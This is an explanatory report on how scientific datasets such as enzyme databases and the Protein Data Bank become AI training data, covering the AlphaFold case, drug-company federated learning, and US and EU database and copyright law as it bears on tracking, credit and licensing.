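# Scientists' datasets as AI training data: whether they can be tracked, credited or licensed

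## How does a scientific dataset end up inside an AI model?

A scientific dataset is an organised collection of measurements, images, sequences or annotations made for research, such as genome sequences, archives of protein structures or tables of reaction rates. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these datasets to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. They often do so without asking, naming or paying the people who made the data. Whether anyone can track this use, credit the makers or license the data depends first on how data reach a model and what remains of them afterwards.

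*Data and AI for science* (Norori, Albornoz and McBride, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, distinguishes scientific data (the original observations, measurements and records) from scientific knowledge data (the findings that researchers draw from them). Both reach AI models, usually by different routes. Datasets also carry metadata (data about the data), such as the name of the laboratory or the temperature of the experiment.

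Suppose a research institute hosts a database of 50,000 measurements of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living cells. Each entry gives the number of molecules that one copy of the enzyme converts per second. It also has a curator's comment ("the paper's first table has a unit error; corrected here"), an image of the curve from which the laboratory read the value, and a link to the source paper. In one entry, the value is 14 molecules per second.

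The best-known real database of this kind is BRENDA, at the Leibniz Institute DSMZ in Germany. Hauenstein, Jeske and colleagues (2025), in *BRENDA in 2026*, count 504,452 entries on reaction speed and binding alone, about ten times the size of the invented database. Curators read published papers and copy the data into about 60 kinds of field. They link each data point to its organism and source paper and, where they can, to the protein's sequence. Scripts flag likely errors, and a curator checks them against the original paper.

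### The makers and what they want

Most of the 50,000 numbers came from other people's laboratories. Experimenters ran the tests and published the results. They or a colleague may also have deposited the underlying files in a repository, a service that stores and shares datasets. Curators selected, checked, corrected and arranged the material, and staff at the host institution keep it online. All these people are the dataset's makers. Funders pay for much of the work and have their own reasons for wanting it reused.

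Researchers mostly favour sharing data but feel poorly rewarded for it. The publisher Springer Nature and the company Digital Science surveyed over 4,700 researchers in 151 countries for *The State of Open Data 2025*. According to Springer Nature's summary, *The State of Open Data* (2025), 81% supported open data and 69% said they get too little credit for sharing theirs, down from 78% in 2020. In the 2023 round, citation of their papers or data ranked high among researchers' motives for sharing. The survey covers opinions about sharing in general and does not settle what researchers would want from an AI company.

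Curators complain instead that users do not know they exist. *Working in biocuration* (Davies, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and on earlier surveys of people who curate biological data. Most hold temporary contracts or must raise the money for their own posts. One described meeting keen users at conferences who were "kind of shocked that there's humans there". Many curators see their work as a public service and remain committed to free access, so they may not all want a fee. They do want stable funding, but *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem*, on the databases of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, describes funding for expert curation as flat or falling while the volume of data grows.

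A data host wants people to find its data and to be able to show that they do. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs HDX, an open platform for data on humanitarian crises, would like chatbots to include its figures in their answers, as long as they report them accurately. It also has to keep the site running, and automated traffic pushed demand on its servers to 20 to 30 times the normal level at peaks in 2025. Its staff can no longer use visitor counts to measure real use.

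Funders want more science out of data they have already paid for. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a programme to make existing datasets usable by AI systems. The German Research Foundation is spending about €22 million over two years on 51 projects to build datasets for AI, according to Helmholtz Imaging's *From Organoids to Earth Observation* (2026). In the same publication, Marie Piraud, a scientist in one of those projects, says that ordinary research grants rarely cover such work because they treat data as a means to producing a paper.

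### First route: a specialist model trained on a whole database

Developers train a specialist model mainly on one kind of scientific data. The most famous specialist model is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical specialist model for enzymes takes in the protein's sequence and the molecule it acts on, and predicts the speed of the reaction.

Such a model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, start out more or less arbitrary. Training corrects them in many small steps. The developer's program feeds in the enzyme from the entry above and gets back a guess, say 900, when the recorded value is 14. The program works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes that change. It repeats this with the other entries, going through the whole set many times, and usually stops when the error on entries kept aside for testing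 no longer falls.

Training directly uses only one of the entry's four parts, the number. The developer normally drops the comment, the image and the link when preparing the training file. The number still reflects the curator's judgement that the value was 14 and not 14,000, but nothing in the file marks it as a judgement.

In practice, several more people handle the data between the database and the model. *Decoding enzyme-substrate interaction topology reveals principles underlying catalytic efficiency and mutational outcomes* (2026) presents Interkcat, an enzyme model trained on a dataset that others had already merged from BRENDA and two other databases, SABIO-RK and UniProt. Merging also changes the data. *Multimodal Protein Language Models for Enzyme Kinetic Parameters* (2026) takes its training set from dated releases of BRENDA and SABIO-RK, and for some quantities it replaces repeated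 measurements of the same enzyme and substrate with their geometric mean, a kind of average. If three laboratories had measured the same pair, the model would be trained on the average of their results instead of each laboratory's figure.

Model builders also add to the datasets they use. *CPI-Pred* found that about 60% of the values it extracted from BRENDA had no identifier for the protein's sequence, which a model needs to use them. It assigned likely sequences with the help of another database, KinMod, so its training set combines work from BRENDA, KinMod and the paper's own team.

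### Second route: papers and web pages in bulk

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is usually a language model. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large, mixed collection of text. The correction procedure is the same as before, but the developer may never have decided to use the enzyme database. The value 14 can enter the collection through the text of the source paper, through a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) that visited the database's site, or through a spreadsheet that a third party posted elsewhere.

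Most large collections of this kind contain scientific papers. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built one, *The Common Pile v0.1*, entirely from openly licensed and public-domain text and published its full composition. After filtering, 6.1 million papers from a single open-access collection supplied 27% of their first model's training tokens. Biomedical articles and preprints from other archives bring the scholarly share to about a third.

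Preparation removes some of the context here too. Kandpal and colleagues removed email addresses from the papers to protect privacy. They also cut repeated text, such as page numbers and licence statements, from some other sources but not from the papers. They collected only text, so they would have left out the image in the enzyme entry. A developer who also trains on images might keep it.

Crawler visits give a host only a rough idea of how its datasets reach AI models. Lloyd (2026), in *Love, Death & Robots*, analysed 50 million access requests to about 30 scholarly publishers and attributed 36% of them to bots. On one US university's open repository, people made only a quarter of the requests. Lloyd runs a company that sells access control, so he has an interest in the problem, but the Centre for Humanitarian Data describes much the same thing. Some bots pose as others, and a host cannot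 tell from its logs whether a page that a bot copied ended up in a training set.

### What remains in the weights

After training, the developer can delete all the data and the model will still run, because it keeps only its weights. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,838 gigabytes of text. Stored at two bytes per weight, which is common practice, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes. That is less than a hundredth of the size of the text, so the model cannot contain a full copy of it.

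A model can contain pieces of its training data. It is more likely to memorize text that recurs many times in the data, and may then reproduce that text word for word. This is one reason Kandpal and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which they defined as documents sharing more than 90% of their 20-token sequences.

Apart from such memorised pieces, the model doesn't store the enzyme's entry in any one place. The correction from that entry changed a great many weights slightly, and every other entry changed the same weights. If the specialist model later predicts 15 for that enzyme, the prediction depends partly on the recorded 14 and partly on thousands of measurements on similar proteins, and the ordinary procedure doesn't record how much each contributed. A chatbot without a search tool has the same difficulty when a user asks for its source. It produces a reference the way it produces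 any other text, by predicting likely words, and the reference may be right, slightly wrong or made up. Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing outputs back to the training data that influenced them as an active area of research.

### Third route: fine-tuning and retrieval

A developer can also add scientific data to an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so everything in the last few paragraphs applies to it.

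Wei, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the dark matter*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to extract enzyme measurements from papers. They needed only 62 hand-curated articles, 52 for training and 10 for checking the model. The fine-tuned model then read 137,892 papers and extracted 218,095 entries, including 89,544 values missing from BRENDA. Reading those papers did not change the model's weights, but the team used the extracted values to retrain several specialist models, whose predictions improved. Software for this sort of work is becoming a standard product. For example, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, present a Dataset Curator for scientists.

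Retrieval means looking up a source when someone asks a question, without changing the model's weights. A program searches an index or queries a database and copies the matching passage into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that input. For the enzyme database, the program would fetch the whole entry, with the 14, the comment and the link. The program records the address it fetched from, so it can print that address under the answer, which is usually not possible for what a model learned in training.

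The link shows which page the program fetched, but the model may still misread that page or answer from its weights instead. If the program fetched somebody's copy of the database, the link will name the copy. Wei and colleagues had the source papers, so they could search each one for the numbers in the model's output. They set aside 15,444 rows, about 7%, as possibly made up. Nobody can run that check on a prediction that comes from the weights alone.

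One company may both train on a site and retrieve from it. Lloyd lists three OpenAI bots: GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot indexes sites so they can appear in answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to a user's actions. A host that wants its data in answers but not in model weights has to treat these bots differently.

### Tracking, credit and licensing

The makers of the enzyme database might want to track their data, which means finding out whether a certain model used it. That question has a factual answer, even if nobody outside the company can find it out. They might want credit, meaning public acknowledgement, usually by citation. Or they might want to license the data, which means setting terms for training and holding developers to them.

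A developer can credit a database by naming it in a paper, as the Interkcat paper does by citing the merged set and the three databases behind it. Tracking matters when the developer doesn't name the sources. Even then, finding out that a model used a database doesn't identify the laboratory that measured a particular value, unless someone has kept the link from the database entry to the original paper. BRENDA has 173,164 references, too many to list in a bibliography.

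Licensing depends more heavily on tracking, because a host that cannot detect a breach will struggle to enforce its terms. Tracking can also depend on licensing, since a licence can require the developer to keep a provenance record, which documents where data came from, who made them and on what terms. A licence can also make citation a condition of use. It has force only if it is backed by a legal right or control over access to the files.

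An AI developer can pay a flat fee for the whole database without knowing how much each entry affected the model. Dividing the fee among the laboratories according to the value of their data would require a contribution estimate, a calculation of how much each piece of training data contributed to the model's performance or output. This estimate is different from credit, because a laboratory could be named in every citation even if its measurements made almost no difference to the model, or go uncited even if they made a large one.

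## What did the Protein Data Bank get in return for AlphaFold?

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures. DeepMind publicly thanked the archive and gave biologists a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures. It paid nothing and did not individually credit the scientists who had supplied the archive's structures. The archive's terms did not require DeepMind to give anything in return, so the thanks and the database were voluntary.

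### The archive and what it cost

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers usually grow a crystal of the protein and work out where its atoms are from how it scatters X-rays. This can take months or years. The PDB opened in 1971 with seven such structures and now holds more than 240,000. Burley, Piehl and colleagues (2024), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, count more than 60,000 people who have deposited structures.

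Depositing structures was voluntary at first. Crystallographers agreed on guidelines in 1989, and eventually most journals accepted a paper on a new structure only if its authors had deposited the data. Many depositors therefore shared their structures partly because they could not publish otherwise.

Data centres in the United States, Europe and Japan run the archive together as the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB). Their curators check each deposit for inconsistencies, compare its amino acid sequence with sequence databases and standardise the names of atoms in any bound molecules. Each structure gets a public validation report. Since 2008 crystallographers have had to deposit their experimental measurements too, so the centres can test the proposed atomic positions against them.

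Public agencies and charities pay for the Protein Data Bank. In 2023 the US centre, RCSB PDB, budgeted about $7.5 million in federal grants for taking in, storing and distributing data. That came to about $420 for each new structure it processed and about $10 a year for each one in storage. The centre estimates that repeating the experiments behind the 214,070 structures then in the archive would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $100,000 each. That estimate comes from people who have to justify the archive's budget. It also measures laboratory costs, and a buyer might have paid much less for the files.

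wwPDB's *Usage Policy* places the Protein Data Bank's files under CC0, a public domain dedication that lets anyone use them for any purpose. Users are "encouraged to attribute the original authors" where possible. The archive adopted CC0 in August 2021, after DeepMind had trained and announced AlphaFold 2. But according to RCSB PDB's *PDB adopts a standard Creative Commons open source license*, the earlier terms gave the same open access, and companies could use the data free of charge under both.

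### What the public data contributed

AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it only on public data, according to *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. DeepMind used several public resources for different purposes.

The PDB supplied the protein structures that served as correct answers in AlphaFold's training. Training adjusted the model so that its predicted shapes came closer to those structures, just as an enzyme model is adjusted to fit recorded reaction speeds.

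UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, supplied clues about how proteins fold. Related proteins in different species usually fold in much the same way, although their sequences differ. If the amino acid at position 85 tends to change whenever the one at position 20 does, the two positions are probably touching in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. To expose such patterns, a program lines up the related sequences in a grid, with equivalent amino acids in the same column, and AlphaFold takes this grid as part of its input.

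The grid improves with more related sequences. MGnify, a metagenomic database, adds sequences from DNA that researchers collect directly from places such as soil or seawater, without growing the organisms in a laboratory. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, said in EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe* that he expected MGnify's growth to be very important for the model's accuracy. EMBL is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, whose bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, helps to run all these databases.

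Curators' notes also helped. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and the team could not at first explain why some proteins had long stretches of low confidence. They found the explanation in UniProt's notes on disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. A full list of AlphaFold's training data would therefore miss part of what the curators contributed.

Burley and colleagues argue that tools like AlphaFold would not exist without open access to the PDB's curated data. This is very likely true because the model needed many known protein structures to learn from, and no other public collection had nearly as many. But academic groups had the same data for years and did not build such a model first. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, called DeepMind's first win in the field's prediction contest, in 2018, "a serious indictment of academic science",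 given how far academics outnumbered its team. DeepMind's methods, engineers and computers account for some of the model's value, but nobody has calculated how much.

### What came back

The archive got generous public acknowledgement. In the EMBL article, Jumper called public data "essential to the development of AlphaFold" and praised an entire subfield of biology for curating it carefully. When Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a protein designer, all three credited the PDB.

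Citations are harder to assess. By January 2025, papers had cited the US centre's main article about the archive more than 30,000 times, but that count goes back to 2000 and mostly reflects ordinary use by biologists. AlphaFold's own papers received more than 8,000 citations in their first 18 months.

The most valuable return was the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, which DeepMind built with EMBL-EBI. It opened in 2021 with about 350,000 predictions, including most human proteins, and a year later it had more than 200 million. EMBL-EBI judged about 80% of them accurate enough for at least some uses. By January 2023, a million users in 190 countries had used the database.

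Depositors benefit too. For more than 90% of new crystal structures, researchers use an earlier structure or a computer prediction to help interpret their X-ray data. RCSB PDB now offers over a million predictions next to its experimental structures, with a warning that no experiment has confirmed them.

The free AlphaFold database has stricter terms than the Protein Data Bank. It releases its predictions under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use but requires users to name the source. It lists DeepMind as the copyright holder of DeepMind's predictions and asks users to cite the relevant papers. So a company that uses one of those predictions has to credit DeepMind, while DeepMind was only encouraged to credit the people who determined the structures it used.

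The scientists who determined the PDB's structures got no individual credit for AlphaFold. A biologist who uses one structure can cite the paper that reported it, and as of January 2023 such papers had an average of about 38 citations. AlphaFold relied on a large part of the archive, too much to cite paper by paper.

Yet the database can name contributors when their work arrives as a separate dataset. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, outside groups that supply predictions made with AlphaFold 2 are named on the entry pages and in the files. This means the database names a laboratory that ran AlphaFold on thousands of parasite proteins but not one that spent years on a training structure. An addition in October 2026 partly corrects this by linking individual amino acids in the predictions to papers that describe experiments on them. Readers can now reach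 the experimenters' work, although the links concern what the amino acids do and are unrelated to AlphaFold's training.

The Protein Data Bank received no money either. It charges no one, and its listed funders are government agencies, public research organisations and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, with no AI developer among them.

### Tighter terms for AlphaFold 3

DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, which makes it commercially valuable. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Alphabet. Isomorphic got full access and commercial rights, while everyone else could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter criticising the journal *Nature* for publishing the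 paper without fuller details of the model.

DeepMind then raised the daily limit to 20 predictions and promised to release the weights for academic use, which it did with conditions. Around the turn of 2026, Understanding AI described access as strictly non-commercial and at "Google DeepMind's sole discretion". Users may not fine-tune the model or distil it (train another model to copy its outputs). AlphaFold 2's licence was also non-commercial at first and DeepMind later loosened it, but there is no sign so far that it has done the same for AlphaFold 3.

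The ban on distilling is awkward because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. AlphaFold DB's licence lets anyone else train models on AlphaFold 2's predictions too.

Because the experimental data were open, other groups could rebuild AlphaFold 3. The companies ByteDance and Chai Discovery released versions within months, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under an open licence in November 2024. AlQuraishi, now at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold, which builds open versions of DeepMind's models and also publishes its training data. OpenFold released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. The project used roughly $17 million of donated computing, much of it to recreate the sequence grids and predicted structures that DeepMind had not published. R&D World contrasts OpenFold3's Apache 2.0 licence,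 which allows companies to adapt the model, with the restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

| | Commercial use | Training or adapting other models |
|---|---|---|
| PDB structures | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 predictions in AlphaFold DB | Yes, naming the source | Yes, naming the source |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | No, except for Isomorphic | No fine-tuning or distilling |
| OpenFold3 | Yes | Yes |

### Drug companies that share a model and keep their data

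Drug companies have long used the PDB while keeping most of their own structures secret. They hold perhaps 100,000 or more structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, the type of data the public archive lacks. Only about 10,600 PDB structures contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris, a German software company, organises a group of drug companies, originally called the AI Structural Biology Consortium, to train shared models on this private data. The group announced its plans in March 2025 and now has nine members.

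The members use federated learning, which sends the model to the data. For the first project, five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) each installed a copy of OpenFold3 on computers they controlled. They agreed on a common format for the structures and on how to set some aside for testing. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training. Each company's copy went through ten rounds of weight adjustments on that company's structures, then sent out an update of about two gigabytes containing changes to the weights but no structures. A central program combined the five updates into a new version of the model and sent it back for the next cycle. This took about a month of computing, and all five companies had to keep pace, partly so that each contributed equally.

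Each company's security staff had to approve the software first, and only the company's own systems could open the connection. Each company also decides which computations may run on its data. Under a contract, the participating companies receive the model's weights. When the group started, it had no plans to let outsiders use the model.

The five companies contributed 20,167 structures and tested the resulting model on 1,056 others. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of test cases in which the model placed the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The best public model that Apheris tested, Boltz-2, reached about 36.5%, according to 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project. A version trained further on newer public data alone did clearly worse than the shared model, so the private structures seem to explain the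 improvement. The shared model also did better than every version trained on one company's data.

Apheris's team tried to extract the secret structures from the finished model and ran membership tests, which check whether particular data were used in training. Neither method produced a usable leak. To confirm that a compound was in the training set, an attacker would already need its full structure. As of September 2026, the team had not tested the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest rival systems, so its lead over the field as a whole is uncertain. In a second project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly a drug binds to its target.

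The companies get much more for their data than the PDB's depositors did. Each contributor receives the trained model and a share in its ownership, and gives up no secrets. The companies can insist on these terms because nobody can train on their structures without their cooperation. They also started from OpenFold3, a model trained on the PDB, so the archive contributed to their private model but has no claim on it. The PDB's managers would like companies to donate older structures that no longer have commercial value. OpenBind, a UK-led public project, aims to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules and publish them all. It released its first data in August 2026.

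### A public return or a private subsidy?

Funders tend to see AlphaFold as a success for open data. *Open data key to solving the protein structure prediction problem*, from the UK's public research funding agency, UKRI, attributes AlphaFold's success to long-term funding and the data-sharing rules of funders and journals. The PDB was also always intended for commercial use. It held structures for about 88% of the proteins targeted by the 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2018, so companies were making money with the archive's help, without paying it, long before AlphaFold. The files DeepMind used are still available to everyone else.

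The case for calling the Protein Data Bank's contribution a subsidy is strongest for the later models. Public money paid for much of the experimental work and for the curation, while Isomorphic Labs has raised more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). In 2026 Isomorphic announced the Drug Design Engine, a proprietary successor to AlphaFold 3. The company reports that it outperforms Boltz-2 at predicting how strongly drugs bind. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel", which suggests that at least some of its lead comes from its own work.

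Isomorphic did get a subsidy, but so did its competitors. If the PDB had charged for training, Alphabet could easily have paid, but the university groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 might not have been able to, so a fee would probably have left DeepMind with fewer rivals. It would also have brought the archive some income, which matters because taxpayers and charities still pay for its upkeep while each new structure makes better models possible.

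The open-data reading fits AlphaFold 2 well, because the public got back a resource that the archive's own staff could not have produced, on terms that let companies and competitors use it. It fits AlphaFold 3 less well, because DeepMind built on the same public structures but kept most of the commercial value for its sister company. The archive's terms were equally open both times, but DeepMind decided how much to give back and the depositors had no say.

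## Who, if anyone, owns a scientific dataset?

Nobody owns a measured fact, however much it cost to measure. In the United States, anyone is therefore free to copy most of a scientific dataset. In the European Union, the organisation that invested in collecting and checking the data may have a separate right to stop others from copying a large part of them. The scientists and curators who did the work rarely hold that right.

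### Why facts are free

The American rule comes from *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about telephone directories. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a list of its customers' names, towns and numbers. Feist offered to pay to use the list in a directory covering a larger area, and when Rural refused, Feist used it anyway. Rural could prove the copying, because 1,309 of Feist's listings were identical to its own, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. But the Court found that Rural had no right in the listings.

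US copyright covers only original work, which the author must have created independently and with at least a little creativity. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court reasoned that nobody creates a fact. The first person to report one has discovered it, just as a census taker copies population figures from the world. The Court explicitly included scientific facts, so copyright does not stop anyone from copying the speed of an enzyme, even if a laboratory took a year to find it.

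A collection of facts can still be copyrighted if somebody chose or arranged them in an original way. The Court called this copyright "thin" because it covers only the choice, the order and any original wording. A competitor may take the facts and arrange them differently. Rural's list did not qualify even for thin copyright, because it just put the customers in alphabetical order.

Some lower courts had protected collections as a reward for the work of compiling them, an idea known as "sweat of the brow". The Supreme Court rejected this idea. It acknowledged that compilers might feel cheated but called the result "neither unfair nor unfortunate", because copyright exists to promote progress and lets others build on known facts. The Court also traced the originality requirement to the US Constitution, so Congress could not easily extend copyright to facts.

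International law makes the same distinction between a compilation and its data. *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, by Sganga, explains that the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement and the WIPO Copyright Treaty both require countries to protect compilations that are intellectual creations because of how their contents were selected or arranged. Both treaties specify that this protection does not extend to the data. In 1996 the EU proposed another treaty to protect databases that are not original. The United States presented its own draft, but negotiators ran out of time at that December's conference, and later talks produced no treaty.

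### The EU database right

The UK used to grant copyright to collections that had taken a lot of work ("sweat of the brow"), while most continental European countries required some creativity. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) adopted the creativity standard for copyright and added a second right, called the sui generis ("of its own kind") right, which protects investment in a database whether or not the database is original.

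A database qualifies only if its maker has made a substantial investment of money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. In the enzyme database described earlier, reading papers to find values counts as obtaining, checking odd values against the source paper counts as verifying, and sorting everything into searchable fields counts as presenting.

The directive does not specify how much investment is enough. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reports that a German court accepted €4,000. CLARIN's *Related rights and databases*, a guide from a European research infrastructure for language data, suggests that several months of work by a qualified team is probably enough. By either measure, the enzyme database, with its 50,000 curated entries, would easily qualify.

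The holder can prohibit extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, even temporarily, so a developer who downloads the whole enzyme database to a company server is extracting it. Re-utilisation means making all or a substantial part available to the public, for example by posting a copy online. Consulting a database doesn't count as either. Anyone with lawful access to a public database may take small parts of it for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. But the directive forbids repeated, systematic copying of small parts if this unreasonably harms the holder, so a crawler that copies the database one entry at a time may still infringe the holder's right.

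Courts have found it hard to define a substantial part, and according to the European Commission, national courts have drawn the line anywhere from 20% to 50% of the contents. A smaller part can also be substantial if a lot of the investment went into it. If curators spent a year correcting 500 of the 50,000 enzyme entries, those entries might be a substantial part even though they are only 1% of the database. How useful they are to the person copying them makes no difference.

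Under the European Union's directive, the right lasts for 15 years from the 1 January after the database is completed, or after it is published if that happens within those 15 years. For a database first published in 2012, the right expires at the start of 2028. A substantial new investment, which can include a thorough recheck of the contents, gives the resulting version its own term, but the holder has to prove that the investment was substantial. A constantly updated database could therefore stay protected indefinitely. Protection for old versions should still expire, so a developer who kept a copy of a 2008 release could probably use it today.

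Only nationals and residents of EU countries, and organisations based there, qualify automatically for the EU's database right. The EU can extend it by agreement to databases from other countries, but only if those countries offer comparable protection. The United States does not, and several bills to create a similar right have failed in Congress. The US centre that helps to run the Protein Data Bank therefore could not claim the EU right, even if the archive had not put its files in the public domain. The right applies only within the EU, though the UK kept its own version after leaving.

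### Is a measurement created or obtained?

The most important limit on the right comes from four rulings that the EU's highest court gave on the same day, summarised in a press release (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2004). In one, the British Horseracing Board, which organised racing in Britain, had sued the bookmaker William Hill for showing its race data on a betting website. The other three concerned football fixture lists.

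The Court held that investment in obtaining data covers the resources spent on finding and collecting existing materials, but not those spent on creating materials. The Board had decided when and where each race took place and which horses ran, so it had spent its money on creating the data. Its checks on horses and owners before each race were part of the same process and did not count either. William Hill had therefore not taken a substantial part of the Board's database. But the Court confirmed that a holder keeps the right after making a database public or letting others distribute it.

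This helps databases whose curators collect results from published papers. The enzyme database's curators obtained its values, since other laboratories had already measured and reported them. A laboratory that publishes its own measurements is in a less certain position. The European Commission noted in 2018 that the Court of Justice had not decided whether recording something that already exists, such as a person's body temperature or the humidity of the air, counts as obtaining data.

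There is a good case that the laboratory creates its data. The figure of 14 molecules per second did not exist until somebody prepared the enzyme, chose the temperature and calculated the speed from a series of readings. The reasons for excluding fixture lists apply here too. Laboratories would make their measurements without any special right because that is how they do research, just as football leagues would draw up their lists without one. A laboratory may also be the only source of its data, in which case a right over them would come close to a monopoly on the facts.

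The opposite view is that the enzyme worked at that speed long before anyone measured it, and the laboratory only recorded the speed. An English court took this approach to live football data, deciding that a league had a database right in its records of goals, passes and fouls because it had invested heavily in recording events as they happened. The *Feist* opinion concerns copyright but offers some support. If the person who reports a fact has only discovered it, measuring looks like a kind of collecting. The reasoning that denies a laboratory copyright in the United States would then help it claim a database right in Europe.

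A laboratory would still be unwise to rely on the EU database right to protect its own results. Legal scholars who have studied biological databases think the right seldom covers data that research consortia generate themselves. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, narrows the right further by excluding data that connected products obtain or generate. This may include the output of some networked laboratory instruments.

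A laboratory has a stronger claim to the right based on work done after the experiments. The Court accepted that someone who creates data can have the right if they also made a separate, substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the data. Repeating a doubtful experiment before publication is probably part of creating the data, but paying staff to go through ten years of old results, correct the units and build a searchable archive is probably a separate investment.

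By the same test, DeepMind may not own AlphaFold's predictions, on which it claims copyright. Its main expense was generating them, which doesn't count towards a database right. A program calculated the coordinates, so it is not clear that they contain any original expression, which copyright requires.

### Harm to the investment

Copying a substantial part of a protected database is not always unlawful either. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), a search engine had copied a Latvian website's database of job advertisements to its own server so that people could search it together with those of other job sites. The EU Court of Justice found that this was both extraction and re-utilisation, but held that the database's owner could prohibit it only if it put at risk the owner's chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation of the database. It told courts to weigh that interest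 against the interest of users and competitors in reaching the information and building new products from it. It left the Latvian court to decide whether the search engine had caused such a risk.

This test is awkward for science because a free, grant-funded database has no sales to lose, and some scholars conclude that its host would struggle to prove an infringement. The host could reply that it needs visitors to justify its next grant, and that a chatbot answering questions from its data takes them away. The directive's preamble mentions "significant detriment" to the investment, which might include this kind of harm. However, the Court wrote about recovering costs, and a grant has usually covered those already.

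A host that gives academics free access but charges companies has a much stronger case, because a company that copies the data avoids the fee. Even then, the EU's exceptions for text and data mining may permit the copying.

### The enzyme database, layer by layer

If a developer copies all of an enzyme database made by a German institute, the developer's legal position depends on which layer of the data is at issue and where the copying happens.

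| Layer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The number (14) | Free | Free on its own |
| The curator's comment | Copyright in the wording, if original | Copyright in the wording, if original |
| The image of the curve | Copyright in original choices of drawing; the data points are free | The same, and some countries also protect unoriginal photographs |
| The selection and arrangement | Thin copyright, if original | Copyright, if an intellectual creation |
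| The whole database | No further right | Database right, if the investment and the holder qualify |

The number stays free to use in the EU because the directive states that the database right creates no new right in the data themselves. Anyone may take the value 14 from the database, or measure the enzyme again and publish the result. The right applies only when someone takes a substantial part of the contents, which a developer who wants 50,000 training examples has to do unless they collect the values again from the original papers.

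Copyright probably doesn't protect the comment in the example ("the paper's first table has a unit error; corrected here"), because there are only a few ways to say that. A paragraph that compares three conflicting measurements and explains why one is the most reliable would qualify more easily, since the American threshold for originality is very low, but anyone may still repeat the curator's conclusion in their own words. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, an American case about summaries of court decisions, also concerns the originality of editors' notes.

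A program probably drew the curve in a standard format, which leaves little room for originality. But CLARIN points out that some EU countries protect even unoriginal photographs, such as satellite images, so a dataset of microscope images might have more protection there than a table of numbers.

Good scientific practice works against copyright in the selection of data. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the EU Court of Justice in the Latvian case, observed that a useful database should be as complete as possible and easy to search. Such a database usually has nothing original in its selection or arrangement. Curators who include every published enzyme measurement make no creative choice about what goes in. A set of the 500 measurements that one expert trusts most might qualify for copyright, much like a guide to someone's favourite restaurants. A developer who downloads that whole set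 copies the selection along with the numbers.

For most scientific databases, only the EU's database right covers the bulk of what an AI developer wants. Because the right is territorial, the German institute could not use it against copying in the United States.

### Who holds the rights

Copyright in a comment or an original selection first belongs to the people who wrote or made it. The directive lets each EU country decide whether an employer takes over the economic rights in a database that its employees create as part of their work. Curators who do the same job in different countries may therefore differ in whether they keep those rights.

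The database right goes to the person or organisation that takes the initiative and the risk of investing, which the directive calls the "maker" of the database. The preamble excludes subcontractors, and CLARIN advises that if staff create a database as part of their jobs, the right belongs to their employer. An institute that pays curators therefore holds the right, although the curators' hours count towards the investment that gives rise to it.

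A funder would rarely hold the right, since it supplies money but usually does not start or run the database. The law is not entirely clear on this, and countries differ on whether the holder must take both the initiative and the risk. The European Commission has asked whether a bank that lends money to a database's founder could become its legal maker.

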